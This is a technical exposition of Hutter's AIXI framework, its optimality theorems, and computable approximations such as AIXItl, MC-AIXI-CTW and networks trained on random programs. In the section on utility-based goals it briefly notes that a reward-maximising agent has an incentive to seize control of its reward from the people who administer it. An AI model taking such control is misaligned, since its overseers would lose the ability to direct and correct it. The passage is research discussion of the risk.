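The last factor is the probability that the environment produces the percepts eₖ…eₘ in response to the actions aₖ…aₘ. The formula uses this probability to average total reward over percepts and maximises over actions, taking percepts and actions in the order in which they would occur. AIMU is optimal by definition, and a program can compute its actions if μ is computable. Hutter said there was "nothing remarkable" in this part of the theory, which is Bellman's in different notation.

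### Replacing μ with the universal mixture

The agent does not usually know μ. Hutter's step was to put a universal mixture ξ in its place:

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ w_ν ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

The sum runs over every lower semicomputable environment ν. The conventional weight w_ν is 2^(−K(ν)), so each additional bit in an environment's shortest program halves that environment's weight. The actions appear after the bar as conditions, so ξ predicts how the environment will respond to them but assigns them no probability.

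AIXI is the agent that is optimal in ξ. Its Bellman form is the equation above with ξ for μ:

V∗(h) = maxₐ Σ ξ(e | h, a) [ r + V∗(hae) ].

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also gives the whole definition in one line:

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} [ rₖ + … + rₘ ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ} 2^(−|q|).

The line is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal monotone machine, q is a program for it, and |q| is the length of q in bits. U runs q with the actions a₁…aₘ as input and prints percepts. The last sum adds up the weights of the programs that would print exactly e₁…eₘ in response to those actions. The first k − 1 actions and percepts have already happened, so any program that gets one of those percepts wrong is excluded. The bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle k to the last cycle m. Each Σ to its left runs over the percepts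 the environment might return in one cycle, and each max picks the best action given what has happened by then. "Arg max" returns the action itself rather than its value.

Strictly, an average also requires dividing by the total weight of the programs that fit the past. Hutter omits this division because the total is the same for every action the agent could take now.

The line includes only deterministic programs, while the mixture also includes stochastic environments. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) note in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* that the two versions are formally equivalent. This is because a stochastic environment is itself a mixture of deterministic ones.

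Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI differs slightly from AIMU in the environment ξ, because ξ, like M, is only a semimeasure, whereas μ is a proper probability. The recursive and unrolled formulas therefore treat the missing probability differently, which affects how incomputable AIXI is.

### From a table to a tree

AIXI's state is the whole history, so no state recurs and no table entry can be used twice. Hutter had in mind an agent with percepts of about 2¹⁶ bits (as from a video camera), a lifetime of about 2³² cycles, and 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible combinations of action and percept. Such an agent would hardly ever see the same picture twice. A programmer could shrink the table by treating similar histories as one state, but Hutter saw no obvious measure of similarity that would suit all environments. He therefore thought the unrolled formula more natural than a recursive Bellman equation.

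The transition probabilities change too. In a Markov decision process P(s′ | s, a) is a fixed number in the table. AIXI has a posterior prediction,

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w_ν(h) ν(e | h, a),

in which w_ν(h) is the weight of ν after history h. By Bayes' rule this is the original weight times the probability that ν gave to the past percepts, divided by the probability that ξ gave to them. A deterministic environment keeps its place or falls to zero. A random one gains or loses weight gradually. The agent has no separate learning procedure, since updating these weights is all the learning there is.

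AIXI also does not need the random actions or the bonuses for unfamiliar states that many reinforcement learning programs use to explore, because the value of an action already includes what the agent expects to gain by learning from it, as in the example of the two levers. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, stress that this differs from rewarding novelty, because AIXI ignores information it cannot use.

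The search tree grows exponentially with depth. With 2 actions and 4 percepts, each cycle has 8 possible outcomes, so a search 10 cycles deep has 8¹⁰ leaves, about 1.07 billion, and one 20 cycles deep has about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. If the 4 percepts were the states of a known Markov decision process, ten sweeps of value iteration would need only 10 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 320 multiplications of a probability by a value. Both counts leave out the work of finding the probabilities. Value iteration looks them up in a table, while AIXI has to get them from ξ, which no program can compute.

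If the size of the tree were the only difficulty, an error bound would still be possible, as it was for Bellman and Kalaba's planner. It becomes impossible only when the mixture includes every lower semicomputable environment, and AIXI would then have no error bound even with a horizon of one cycle.

### A choice between two environments

An example with two environments shows how the formula determines when the agent explores. The agent can take a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, or a risky action, which always gives 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. The first environment has weight 0.4 and the second 0.6.

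With one cycle left, the agent chooses the safe action (value 0.5) over the risky one (value 0.4). With two cycles left, it has more plans to compare, because its second action may depend on the first percept.

| Policy over two cycles | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Average, weight 0.4 on first | Average, weight 0.3 on first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
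| Safe, risky | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Risky, safe | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Risky, risky | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Risky, then repeat it only if it paid | 2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.95 |

At weight 0.4 the last policy is best, so the agent tries the risky action although it expects to lose 0.1 on that cycle. At weight 0.3 it takes the safe action twice.

The table also shows why the maxima and sums have to alternate. If the agent had to fix both actions in advance, all the maxima would come before the sums, and its best expected reward at weight 0.4 would be 1.0. If it knew the environment beforehand, the sum over environments would come first, and its expected reward would be 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. The true value, 1.1, lies between the two, and is 0.3 below the second because the agent doesn't know the environment beforehand. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in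 General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that this upper bound holds in general, so the optimal value in a mixture never exceeds the weighted average of the optimal values in its environments.

For a lifetime of m cycles and weight w on the first environment, trying the risky action first is worth mw + (m − 1)(1 − w)/2, and playing safe throughout is worth m/2. Trying the risky action is better when w exceeds 1/(m + 1). At weight 0.3, a third cycle is enough to make the attempt worthwhile (1.6 against 1.5). If the weight were exponentially small, such as 2^(−20), the agent would try the risky action only with more than a million cycles ahead of it.

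### How long the agent should plan for

The agent's behavior thus depends on the lifetime m, and Hutter called the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in his model. A fixed m is right if somebody knows when the agent will stop, but usually nobody does. Discounting by γ per cycle removes the need for a final date, but it introduces a time scale of 1/(1 − γ) cycles that is just as arbitrary.

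Hutter considered weighting the reward in cycle k by k^(−α), with α above 1, which makes the effective horizon roughly proportional to the agent's age. He observed that, similarly, people aged k seldom plan for much more than another k years. He favoured the discount 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the complexity of the number k. Its effective horizon grows faster than any computable function, but an environment can make the agent less patient by giving smaller rewards later.

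Letting m go to infinity without a discount can fail badly. In Hutter's example, an agent that works for √l days in a row may then take l days of holiday, and only holidays give reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100, for a total reward of 100. Alternating 2 days of work with 4 of holiday would give only about 73. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should work before its holiday, so an immortal agent works forever and collects no reward. AIMU fails in the same way even though it knows the rule perfectly, so the failure is not caused by having to learn the rule.

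### What Hutter proved, and what he expected

The firmest result is that Solomonoff's bound on prediction error carries over to ξ with almost the same proof. Veness and colleagues show that, for a computable environment μ, the expected sum of squared errors is again at most K(μ) × ln 2, whatever actions the agent takes. Hutter showed that predictions several cycles ahead also converge. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, states, with credit to Jan Leike, that AIXI therefore learns the true value of its own policy. This property is called on-policy value convergence.

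The restriction to on-policy convergence is serious. In the earlier example with two environments, an agent that gives the first a weight of 0.3 and always looks exactly two cycles ahead will play safe. It receives the predicted reward of 0.5, learns nothing about the risky action and faces the same choice in the next cycle. Its forecast of its own reward is always exactly right, but if the first environment is the true one, it forever earns half of what AIMU would earn. Hutter wrote that for AIXI's actions to approach AIMU's, ξ would also have to converge for the actions the agent does not take. He called environments in which this happens uniform, but many environments of interest are not uniform.

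The value of a policy in the mixture ξ is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments. AIXI maximises its value in ξ, so by construction no policy has a higher expected reward averaged over all the environments with these weights. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. Hutter compared it to the standard Bayesian solution of bandit problems (slot machines with unknown chances of paying out), which statisticians accept as optimal for a given prior. On that view, a theorem comparing AIXI with AIMU only measures how much harder the problem is when μ is unknown. Hutter also used the average to rank agents, calling one policy at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward under ξ is at least as high after every history. AIXI comes first in this ranking by definition. He believed that the ranking captures what people mean by intelligence,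 but acknowledged that he had not proved it reliable.

AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Every environment has positive weight, so such a policy would have a higher average than AIXI, which contradicts the previous result. In the table, "risky, safe" is not Pareto optimal, because the last policy earns more in the first environment and the same in the second. The two policies that pass the test are the last one, which explores, and "safe, safe", which never does, so the test does little to show which is sensible. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as only a necessary condition.

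He also proved a stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality, under which a rival policy's weighted gains can never exceed its weighted losses. With weights of 0.4 on the first environment and 0.6 on the second, switching from the last policy to "safe, safe" loses 1 in the first and gains 0.5 in the second, which gives a weighted loss of 0.4 and a weighted gain of 0.3.

None of this guarantees that the agent will do well in its actual environment. The closest property to such a guarantee is self-optimization, which means that as the lifetime grows, the agent's average reward per cycle approaches what AIMU would get in every environment of the class. Hutter proved in 2002 that the Bayes-optimal agent for a class is self-optimizing whenever any policy is. The proof bounds the agent's shortfall in an environment by the other policy's average shortfall across the class, divided by the environment's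 weight. In the example with weight 0.3, a policy that tries the risky action once and then does whatever is better loses nothing in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, or 0.35 on average. The Bayesian agent can therefore lose at most 0.35/0.3, or 1.17, in the first environment over its entire life, so its loss per cycle becomes negligible as the lifetime grows. The theorem does not cover the agent that only ever looks two cycles ahead, because it requires a horizon that grows with the lifetime. Classes that have a self-optimizing policy include Markov decision processes in which the agent can always get back to every state.

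No policy is self-optimizing for every computable environment. Hutter's counterexample has two environments and two actions. In one environment, taking action 1 first leads to heaven, with reward 1 forever, and taking action 0 first leads to hell, with reward 0 forever. In the other, the outcomes are reversed. Either first action leads to hell in one of the two environments, so no policy can be self-optimizing for both.

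Even without traps, action is much harder to learn than prediction. If only one of N actions is rewarded, an agent has to try them one at a time and may fail N − 1 times, a number on the order of 2^K(μ). With a 20-bit action, that is about a million errors. A predictor sees the correct symbol after every mistake, so its errors grow with K(μ) rather than 2^K(μ). Hutter could not even prove that AIXI predicts as well as Solomonoff's method when the environment rewards correct predictions. For a deterministic sequence, he bounded the number of AIXI's errors by a multiple of 2^K. His proof shows only that each error eliminates at least one program, whereas an error in Solomonoff's setting eliminates about half of the remaining weight. He suspected that the true number was far smaller, but in 2012 he still described the rigorous results on this as weak and limited.

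His main claim went beyond all these theorems. He wrote, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", meaning that no program could learn to solve problems significantly faster. One way he proposed to make this precise was to count the cycles in which AIXI's action differs from the one AIMU would take after the same history. A fall into hell then counts as a single error, which seems fair because the agent had no means of knowing. He claimed that the proportion of such errors tends to zero in every environment "of relevance", though strange exceptions might exist. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that the stronger conjecture, that AIXI comes to act optimally in every computable environment, later failed for some choices of universal prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that AIXI can score close to zero when its score is averaged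 using a different universal prior from its own.

### In what sense AIXI is a solution

In 2012, Hutter described AIXI as a mathematical "solution" (his quotation marks) of the AI problem, by which he means building systems that can solve a wide range of tasks thought to require human-level intelligence. In the same passage, he called AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", because its actions are only limit computable.

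Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence because the field of artificial intelligence had none. Researchers improved methods for particular tasks but had no agreed standard for judging which method was closer to general intelligence. Hutter compared the situation to set theory before mathematicians settled on its axioms. He proposed to start with a formula for the ideal agent and derive practical methods as approximations to it. He calls the theory complete, meaning that it leaves nothing for the user to fill in, whereas Bayesian statistics leaves the prior open. "Complete" is too strong, because a user must still choose the universal machine and the horizon. Hutter partly concedes this by using the phrase "essentially unique".

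Veness and colleagues more modestly compare AIXI, as a principle, to minimax, the rule of choosing the move whose worst outcome is best. Minimax defines correct play in chess but doesn't provide a way to compute it in time. Even this comparison is slightly generous to AIXI, since a computer with unlimited time could carry out minimax for chess. Bellman's equation defines an optimal policy and also gives a procedure for finding one, whereas Hutter's only defines it. Hutter called incomputability the theory's major drawback and devoted a chapter of his 2003 overview to a time-bounded version, AIXItl.

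### Goals other than reward, and environments that end

AIXI's goal is to maximise an external reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended the definition to agents with other goals, partly because an agent that maximises an external reward has an incentive to seize control of it from the people who administer it. Rewards are optional for their agent because it has a utility function, which assigns a number to each whole history of actions and percepts. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the universal mixture.

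The utility function has to be continuous, which guarantees that an optimal policy exists. Continuity means that as more of a history is fixed, the utilities of all its possible continuations converge to a single number. Discounted reward is continuous because rewards count for less and less the further away they are. In Wyeth and Hutter's example of a utility function that isn't continuous, an agent has a button that works once, and pressing it in cycle t brings an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more cycle before pressing always brings a higher reward, but never pressing it brings nothing, so no policy is optimal.

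General utilities also raise a question that was hidden when utility was a sum of rewards, which is how to value a history when the environment stops producing percepts, as some environments in the mixture do. One interpretation is that the agent dies. The finite history then needs its own utility, which for a sum of rewards is the total collected by then. The other interpretation is that the missing probability represents ignorance. The program predicts nothing further, but the world may continue in any way, so the agent has a family of probability distributions instead of one. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent that judges each policy by its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the family, which is equivalent to computing expected utility with a Choquet integral.

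If rewards are never negative and zero is a possible reward, the two readings give the same values, because the worst possible outcome after the predictions end is zero reward. Otherwise they can lead to different choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the reward in cycle t is weighted by 2^(−t). Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it is taken, there is a probability of 1/2 that the environment ends before giving the reward. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1. On the death reading, always taking action 2 has a value of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent prefers action 1. On the ignorance reading, the worst continuation still gives 1 per cycle, because 1 is the lowest possible reward in this example. Always taking action 2 then gives 1 in every cycle, plus another 1 in each cycle that the environment survives. Its value is 1 + 1/3 =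 4/3, so the agent prefers action 2.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death. They add that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest that someone might still find a better-founded way to redistribute the missing probability, as Solomonoff had always wanted.

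## Computable substitutes for AIXI (since 2000)

AIXI needs an incomputable predictor and a search tree too large for any computer to explore. A computable substitute must replace the predictor, and it usually searches only part of the tree. Leike and Hutter proved that, for some universal machines, no approximation of AIXI has an error bound, so for those machines any substitute with an error bound must be approximating a different agent.

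### AIXItl

Hutter first considered simply planning in a mixture of only those environments whose programs have at most l bits and run for at most t steps. A computer can do this exactly, in time of order 2^l × t for each leaf of the search tree. But he could only expect the resulting agent to beat planners that know one such environment and search it by brute force. In chess, that means beating any brute-force minimax program with t steps per move, and such a program plays badly for any reasonable t. Hutter wanted to compete with every program that runs in the allowed time, including those that use better methods to find good moves.

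AIXItl therefore searches over policies instead of environments. In every cycle, each candidate program outputs an action and a number w, which estimates the expected reward the program will collect from then on. AIXItl follows the program with the highest w. Since a program could output an arbitrarily high w, AIXItl admits only programs for which w, after every history, is at most the value of the program's own policy in the universal mixture ξ.

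The value in ξ can't be computed, so nobody can check a claimed value against it. A mathematical proof can sometimes still show that the claim isn't an overestimate, because that doesn't require knowing the exact value. For instance, a program could approximate ξ from below for a million steps, plan with the result, and claim the value it finds. The estimates only rise as the approximation continues, so the claim can't be too high, and this is provable for any number of steps. With enough steps, such claims get arbitrarily close to the optimal value.

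The algorithm has a setup phase and a cycle:

1. List all strings of l_P bits and check whether each one is a proof, in a fixed formal logic, that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs with such proofs, and drop those longer than l bits.
2. In each cycle, run every remaining program for at most t steps. A program that doesn't answer in time gets a claim of zero.
3. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, read the percept, and repeat step 2.

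The proofs are checked only once, which takes time of order l_P² × 2^(l_P). Each cycle then takes time of order t × 2^l, because up to 2^l programs have to run. If l = 100, the length of about a dozen characters of text, and each program runs for a microsecond, one action could take 4 × 10¹⁶ years. Checking the proofs would take even longer, since a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

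Hutter proved that, after every history, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any program that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle and has a proof of at most l_P bits that it never overrates itself. He calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" on this basis, but the ordering ranks agents by the claims they can justify, not by the reward they earn. A program that acts brilliantly but can justify only a claim of zero has no influence. The theorem also doesn't cover programs that never overrate themselves but have no short proof of this, and some may have no proof at all. Control can also pass to a different program in every cycle, although each program's claim assumes that it stays in control. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through.

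The proofs guarantee that the selected program, if left in control, has a value at least as high as its own estimate. They give no upper limit on what AIXI could achieve after the same history, so the gap between the program's value and AIXI's remains unknown. Hutter expected AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as l, t and l_P grow, though under one deliberately bad universal prior AIXItl never acts.

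### Context trees in place of programs

In work published between 2009 and 2011, Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that runs on an ordinary workstation. It replaces the mixture over all programs with context tree weighting, an existing method for predicting bits, and the full expectimax with Monte Carlo tree search.

Context tree weighting works with prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the last few. One such tree might use coin A if the last bit was 1. If the last bit was 0, it uses coin B if the bit before that was 1 and coin C if it was 0. The coins' biases are unknown, so each leaf estimates the bias of its own coin. After *a* zeros and *b* ones at a leaf, the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimate. This is Laplace's rule with ½ added to each count instead of 1.

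The method averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D, because nobody knows in advance which tree suits the data. The weight of a tree is 2^(−n), where n is the length of a code for its shape. The code has a 1 for each branching and a 0 for each leaf, except that leaves at the maximum depth need no symbol. If D is 3, the tree with coins A, B and C has the code 10100 and a weight of 1/32. This weighting preserves AIXI's preference for simple models, but with a computable code length.

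There are 5 trees of depth at most 2, 677 of depth at most 4, and 458,330 of depth at most 5. The experiments used depths up to 96, so no computer could have considered the trees one by one. Context tree weighting avoids this by storing counts in a single full tree. Every node has a KT probability, which is the probability that the KT rule gives to all the bits observed in that node's context. The node's weighted probability is then

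P(node) = ½ × KT(node) + ½ × P(first child) × P(second child),

and at the maximum depth it is just KT(node). The two halves stand for "stop branching here" and "branch further". Multiplying out the recursion gives exactly the weighted sum over all trees. A new bit changes only the D + 1 nodes between the root and one leaf, so the work grows in proportion to D.

The sequence 0101…, which defeats Laplace's rule, is a good test with D = 1. The first 0 serves only as context, and the next four bits are 1, 0, 1, 0. The root's counts are two 0s and two 1s, so its KT probability is 3/128. The node for "after a 0" has a count of two 1s, and the node for "after a 1" has a count of two 0s, so each has a KT probability of 3/8. Their product is 9/64, six times the root's probability, so the branching tree now has 6/7 of the weight. It predicts a 1 next with probability 5/6, while the tree without branches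 still gives 1/2. The weighted average is 11/14, or about 0.79, and the probability of the correct next bit rises towards 1 as the pattern continues.

The model needs two modifications for use in an agent. First, it uses the bits of the agent's actions as context but never predicts them, because the agent chooses them. Second, each bit of the percept has its own tree, so the model can learn, for example, that one bit of the observation matters for the reward and another doesn't.

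### Monte Carlo tree search

To choose an action, the agent simulates possible futures with its learned model. Its search tree alternates between decision nodes, where it picks an action, and chance nodes, where the model produces a percept. One simulation has four stages:

1. Starting from the present history, move down the existing tree. Select an action at each decision node and draw a percept from the model at each chance node.
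2. On reaching the edge of the tree, add one new node.
3. From there to the horizon, m cycles ahead, choose actions at random and draw percepts from the model.
4. Add up the rewards, and update the average reward and the visit count of every node on the path.

In the first stage, the search selects the action with the highest score, which is the action's average reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, plus a bonus of C√((log T)/Tₐ). T is the number of visits to the decision node, Tₐ is the number of times the action has been tried there, and C is a constant. Suppose C is 1 and, after 100 visits, one action has averaged 0.6 over 80 trials and the other 0.5 over 20. With natural logarithms, their scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so the search tries the second action again. The search uses most of its simulations on promising actions, but it eventually tries every action again.

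Within a simulation, the context trees learn from the simulated percepts as if they were real, and the agent undoes these updates afterwards. The search can therefore favor an action because of the information it would provide, as AIXI does, but only if that information leads to more reward within m cycles. In the experiments, m was between 2 and 12. Veness and colleagues found this horizon too short to rely on for exploration, so during training their agent also took random actions, with a probability that fell over time.

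### The experiments of 2010

The test domains were small problems with hidden or noisy information, and the agent started out knowing none of their rules. In Tiger, for example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent gets a reward of −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for finding the gold, and −1 for listening, which gives the right answer 85 percent of the time. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts on a chair. It can hear the tiger only while seated, but has to stand up before it can open a door.

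After a learning phase, Veness and colleagues switched off the random actions and measured the agent's average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table shows how much experience and search the agent used to come close to optimal play on a workstation with two quad-core processors. The last column gives the results for an agent that used the same model and number of simulations but built no search tree beyond the first action.

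| Domain | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward | Without a search tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
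| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. The search tree made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the agent has to listen, stand and open a door in that order. In most of the other domains, learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

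The agent did at least as well as U-Tree and Active-LZ in every comparison. Both also learn from histories, but they act on a stored table of values instead of searching. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and could not play tic-tac-toe because it has to list every possible percept in each cycle. U-Tree did well in most domains, but its tests for when to add a branch limited it to 50,000 cycles in two days of training. U-Tree had no public version, so Veness and colleagues wrote and tuned their own.

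The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ hidden states, in which the agent sees only nearby walls and whatever is in its line of sight. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors. No optimal score is known for this game.

### Convergence within a model class

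The guarantees for MC-AIXI-CTW cover environments in which the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles and this dependence never changes. If the trees are deep enough, the model's total expected squared error after n cycles is at most of order log n, so the average error per cycle goes to zero. The error in the values the model assigns to any fixed policy has a similar bound, which grows with the cube of the planning horizon. Calculating either bound requires knowing the size of the tree that describes the true environment.

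The search has a weaker guarantee. Its estimates converge to the expectimax values for m cycles as the number of simulations goes to infinity, but the theorem doesn't bound the error after 500 simulations. Context tree weighting is computable, so a full expectimax over its predictions could in principle give exact values, but Veness and colleagues settled for estimates to get an answer in seconds.

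They also argue that the agent's average reward approaches the optimum if, in addition, the agent can always recover from its mistakes. They admit that this argument is not completely rigorous, because their theorem requires a countable class of models, but the unknown biases at the leaves make the class uncountable.

These results do not show convergence to AIXI. The depth of 96 bits covers fewer than nine cycles of Tiger and fewer than four of Pac-Man, so the agent can't learn a rule that depends on anything earlier unless later percepts contain information about it. AIXI's predictor would learn to predict the digits of π, which a short program can print, but a context tree of fixed depth would not, however much experience it had. More computation improves the search but does not enlarge this class of models. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with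 real images or sound.

### The Speed Prior

Another option is to keep all the programs and give less weight to the slow ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a weighting, the Speed Prior, in 2002. Its definition uses a schedule for running programs. In phase i, each program p of at most i bits runs for 2^(i − |p|) steps, where |p| is its length. Then

S(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) × (the sum of 2^(−|p|) over the programs p that print x in phase i).

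If a program needs twice as many steps to print x, it first prints x one phase later, which halves its contribution to S(x). Running time does not affect a program's contribution to Solomonoff's prior M.

This change gives S an error bound. The weights within one phase add up to at most one, so all the phases after phase n together contribute at most 2^(−n−1) + 2^(−n−2) + … = 2^(−n). Ten phases, or about 2,000 steps, give S(x) with an error below 0.001. The same procedure gives no useful bound for M, because a program still running after phase n could print x later and add its full weight.

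A prediction is a ratio of two such values, so the error must be small compared with S(x). There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits and their values add up to at most one, so a typical string has a value no greater than about 2^(−100). Predicting the next bit after such a string takes more than 100 phases and over 10³⁰ steps. Still, the user knows the remaining error at every stage, as with value iteration.

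The same holds for an agent that plans with the Speed Prior S instead of ξ, once its designer decides how to treat the probability that S, like M, leaves unassigned. The agent's environment model is then computable, so by Leike and Hutter's theorem a program can find an ε-optimal policy if rewards are discounted. That policy is a controlled approximation of the Speed Prior agent, not of AIXI. Because S is a computable predictor, the argument used against Laplace's rule shows that it predicts badly on some computable sequence. The sequence constructed in that argument is slow to generate, since each symbol requires computing S.

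How much this matters depends on whether the world is easy to compute. When Hutter discussed his time-limited mixture, he thought many classification and optimisation problems would be, but he was less sure about games against strong opponents and physical systems such as the chemistry of biomolecules.

### Networks trained on random programs

One can train a neural network to imitate a mixture instead of calculating it. In 2024 Grau-Moya and colleagues generated training sequences by running random programs on universal Turing machines, with limits on program length and running time, and trained networks to predict the next symbol. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* reports that Transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, did better on these data than the other networks. They did worse on sequences whose lengths were not in the training data, which the paper attributes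 to how they encode positions.

Suppose that each training sequence comes from an environment ν chosen with probability w_ν. The expected log loss of any predictor on such data is the entropy of the mixture ξ = Σ w_ν ν, which no predictor can reduce, plus the predictor's divergence from ξ. A network that reaches the minimum loss therefore predicts exactly as ξ does. Once trained, it makes these Bayesian predictions without running any programs.

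Real networks do not reach the minimum loss. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) bound the resulting prediction error. In an environment with prior weight w, the exact mixture has a total squared error of order log(1/w). They prove that a network whose excess loss over a whole sequence is η bits has an error of at most about 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w). The second term can be much larger than the first. With w = 2^(−20) and η = 0.01, the first term is 20 and the second is about 10,500.

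Their proof that such damage can occur is simple. If an environment always prints the same sequence, the mixture may give the first few symbols a probability of only 2^(−20). A predictor could match the mixture except that, after this beginning, it guesses 50:50 for the next 10,485 symbols. Each of these guesses adds at most one bit of loss, but only about one training sequence in a million begins this way, so the average loss rises by less than 0.01 bits. In the environment, each guess has a squared error of 1/2, and the total exceeds 5,000. For the universal mixture, Li and Teng show that infinitely many environments allow errors of order η × 2^K, where K is the environment's complexity in bits.

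The excess error is much smaller on average. If the test environments come from the same prior as the training data, the average is only of order η. If they come from a different prior that gives no environment more than C times its training weight, the bound on the average becomes order log C + Cη. This supports adding synthetic examples of rare but important tasks to the training data, which lowers C.

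The remaining difficulty in getting a controlled approximation is finding η. This requires both the network's loss, which can be estimated from samples, and the entropy of the mixture. That entropy is computable in principle when the programs have fixed limits on length and time, but for the full universal mixture it depends on probabilities that no program can compute.

### Whether language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor

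Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that language models approximate M, even though developers train them mainly on human text rather than on the output of random programs. With arithmetic coding, a language model can compress a text x without loss into about as many bits as its total log loss on x. Wan and Mei combine the compressed text, the number of decoding steps and a random seed for continuing the text into a program for a universal machine that has the model's parameters built in. Adding up the weights of these programs over all seeds gives a quantity M̄(x). Since M(x) includes these programs and others, M̄(x) is at most M(x). Lower training loss shortens the compressed text and so raises M̄(x) towards M(x). In a second theorem, they derive that M̄'s normalised prediction of the next token is approximately the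 same as the language model's.

The inequality is correct but reveals little about language models, because the same construction works for any computable predictor. If Laplace's rule replaced the language model, M̄ would still lie below M and would still rise when the rule fit the data better. Yet on the sequence 0101… Laplace's rule never learns the pattern. To support the argument, the two theorems would have to limit the gap between M̄ and M, and they don't. The second theorem mostly recovers the language model from a quantity built from it.

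Putting the weights into the machine also hides a large constant. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, and the invariance theorem allows complexities on this machine to differ from those on an ordinary one by roughly that much.

Wan and Mei also tested a practical consequence. They built prompts from the examples on which the model had been least confident of the right answer, and found that this improved the classification of spam, emotions and news more than using examples on which it had been confident. The result is useful, but one would expect the same of many learners that can gain more from hard examples than from easy ones.

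Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, deny the claim. They argue on theoretical grounds that minimising log loss makes a model match the distribution of its training data, whatever that is, and that nothing in this objective favours short programs. They add that a later version of Wan and Mei's argument explicitly assumes that M̄ is already close to M. This objection seems right, and it is compatible with the work on random programs, because the training data there come from a mixture weighted by program length, so matching the data means matching such a mixture.

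Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 language model versions, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, against the KT rule on sequences of digits from a known class of 177,591 programs. A mixture that gives the KT rule a weight of 0.10 can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it in total loss. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the KT rule, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 symbols, the three models nearest the bound levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind.

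Solomonoff's predictor M may fall behind the KT rule by as many bits as it takes to write that rule as a program, so the threshold of 3.32 bits does not test whether a model behaves like M. A mixture that gave the rule a weight between 2^(−7) and 2^(−13) would also level off at 7 to 13 bits, as Zenil and colleagues acknowledge for the three best models. The models that keep falling further behind the rule are stronger evidence, because M's total loss must eventually stay within a constant of the rule's, although 256 symbols are too few to exclude a large constant. The models also gave some probability to tokens that were not digits, so part of their loss may come from not recognising the task. The measurements do not prove that no language model behaves like M, but the burden of proof is on those who claim that one does, and they have not yet offered a bound.

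Zenil and colleagues limit their conclusion to purely statistical models. They exempt recent systems such as Fable and Astra, which they say also build explicit models of what they predict.

Even with a perfect predictor, an agent approximating AIXI would still have to search the tree of possible futures, unless it avoided modelling the environment, as the later model-free agent AIQI does. Planning also makes prediction errors more harmful. Li and Teng's average-case result assumes that sequences are distributed as they were in training, but a planner chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward. If the predictor overrates a rare course of action, the planner will tend to choose it, so an error that barely affected the training loss can determine what the agent does.

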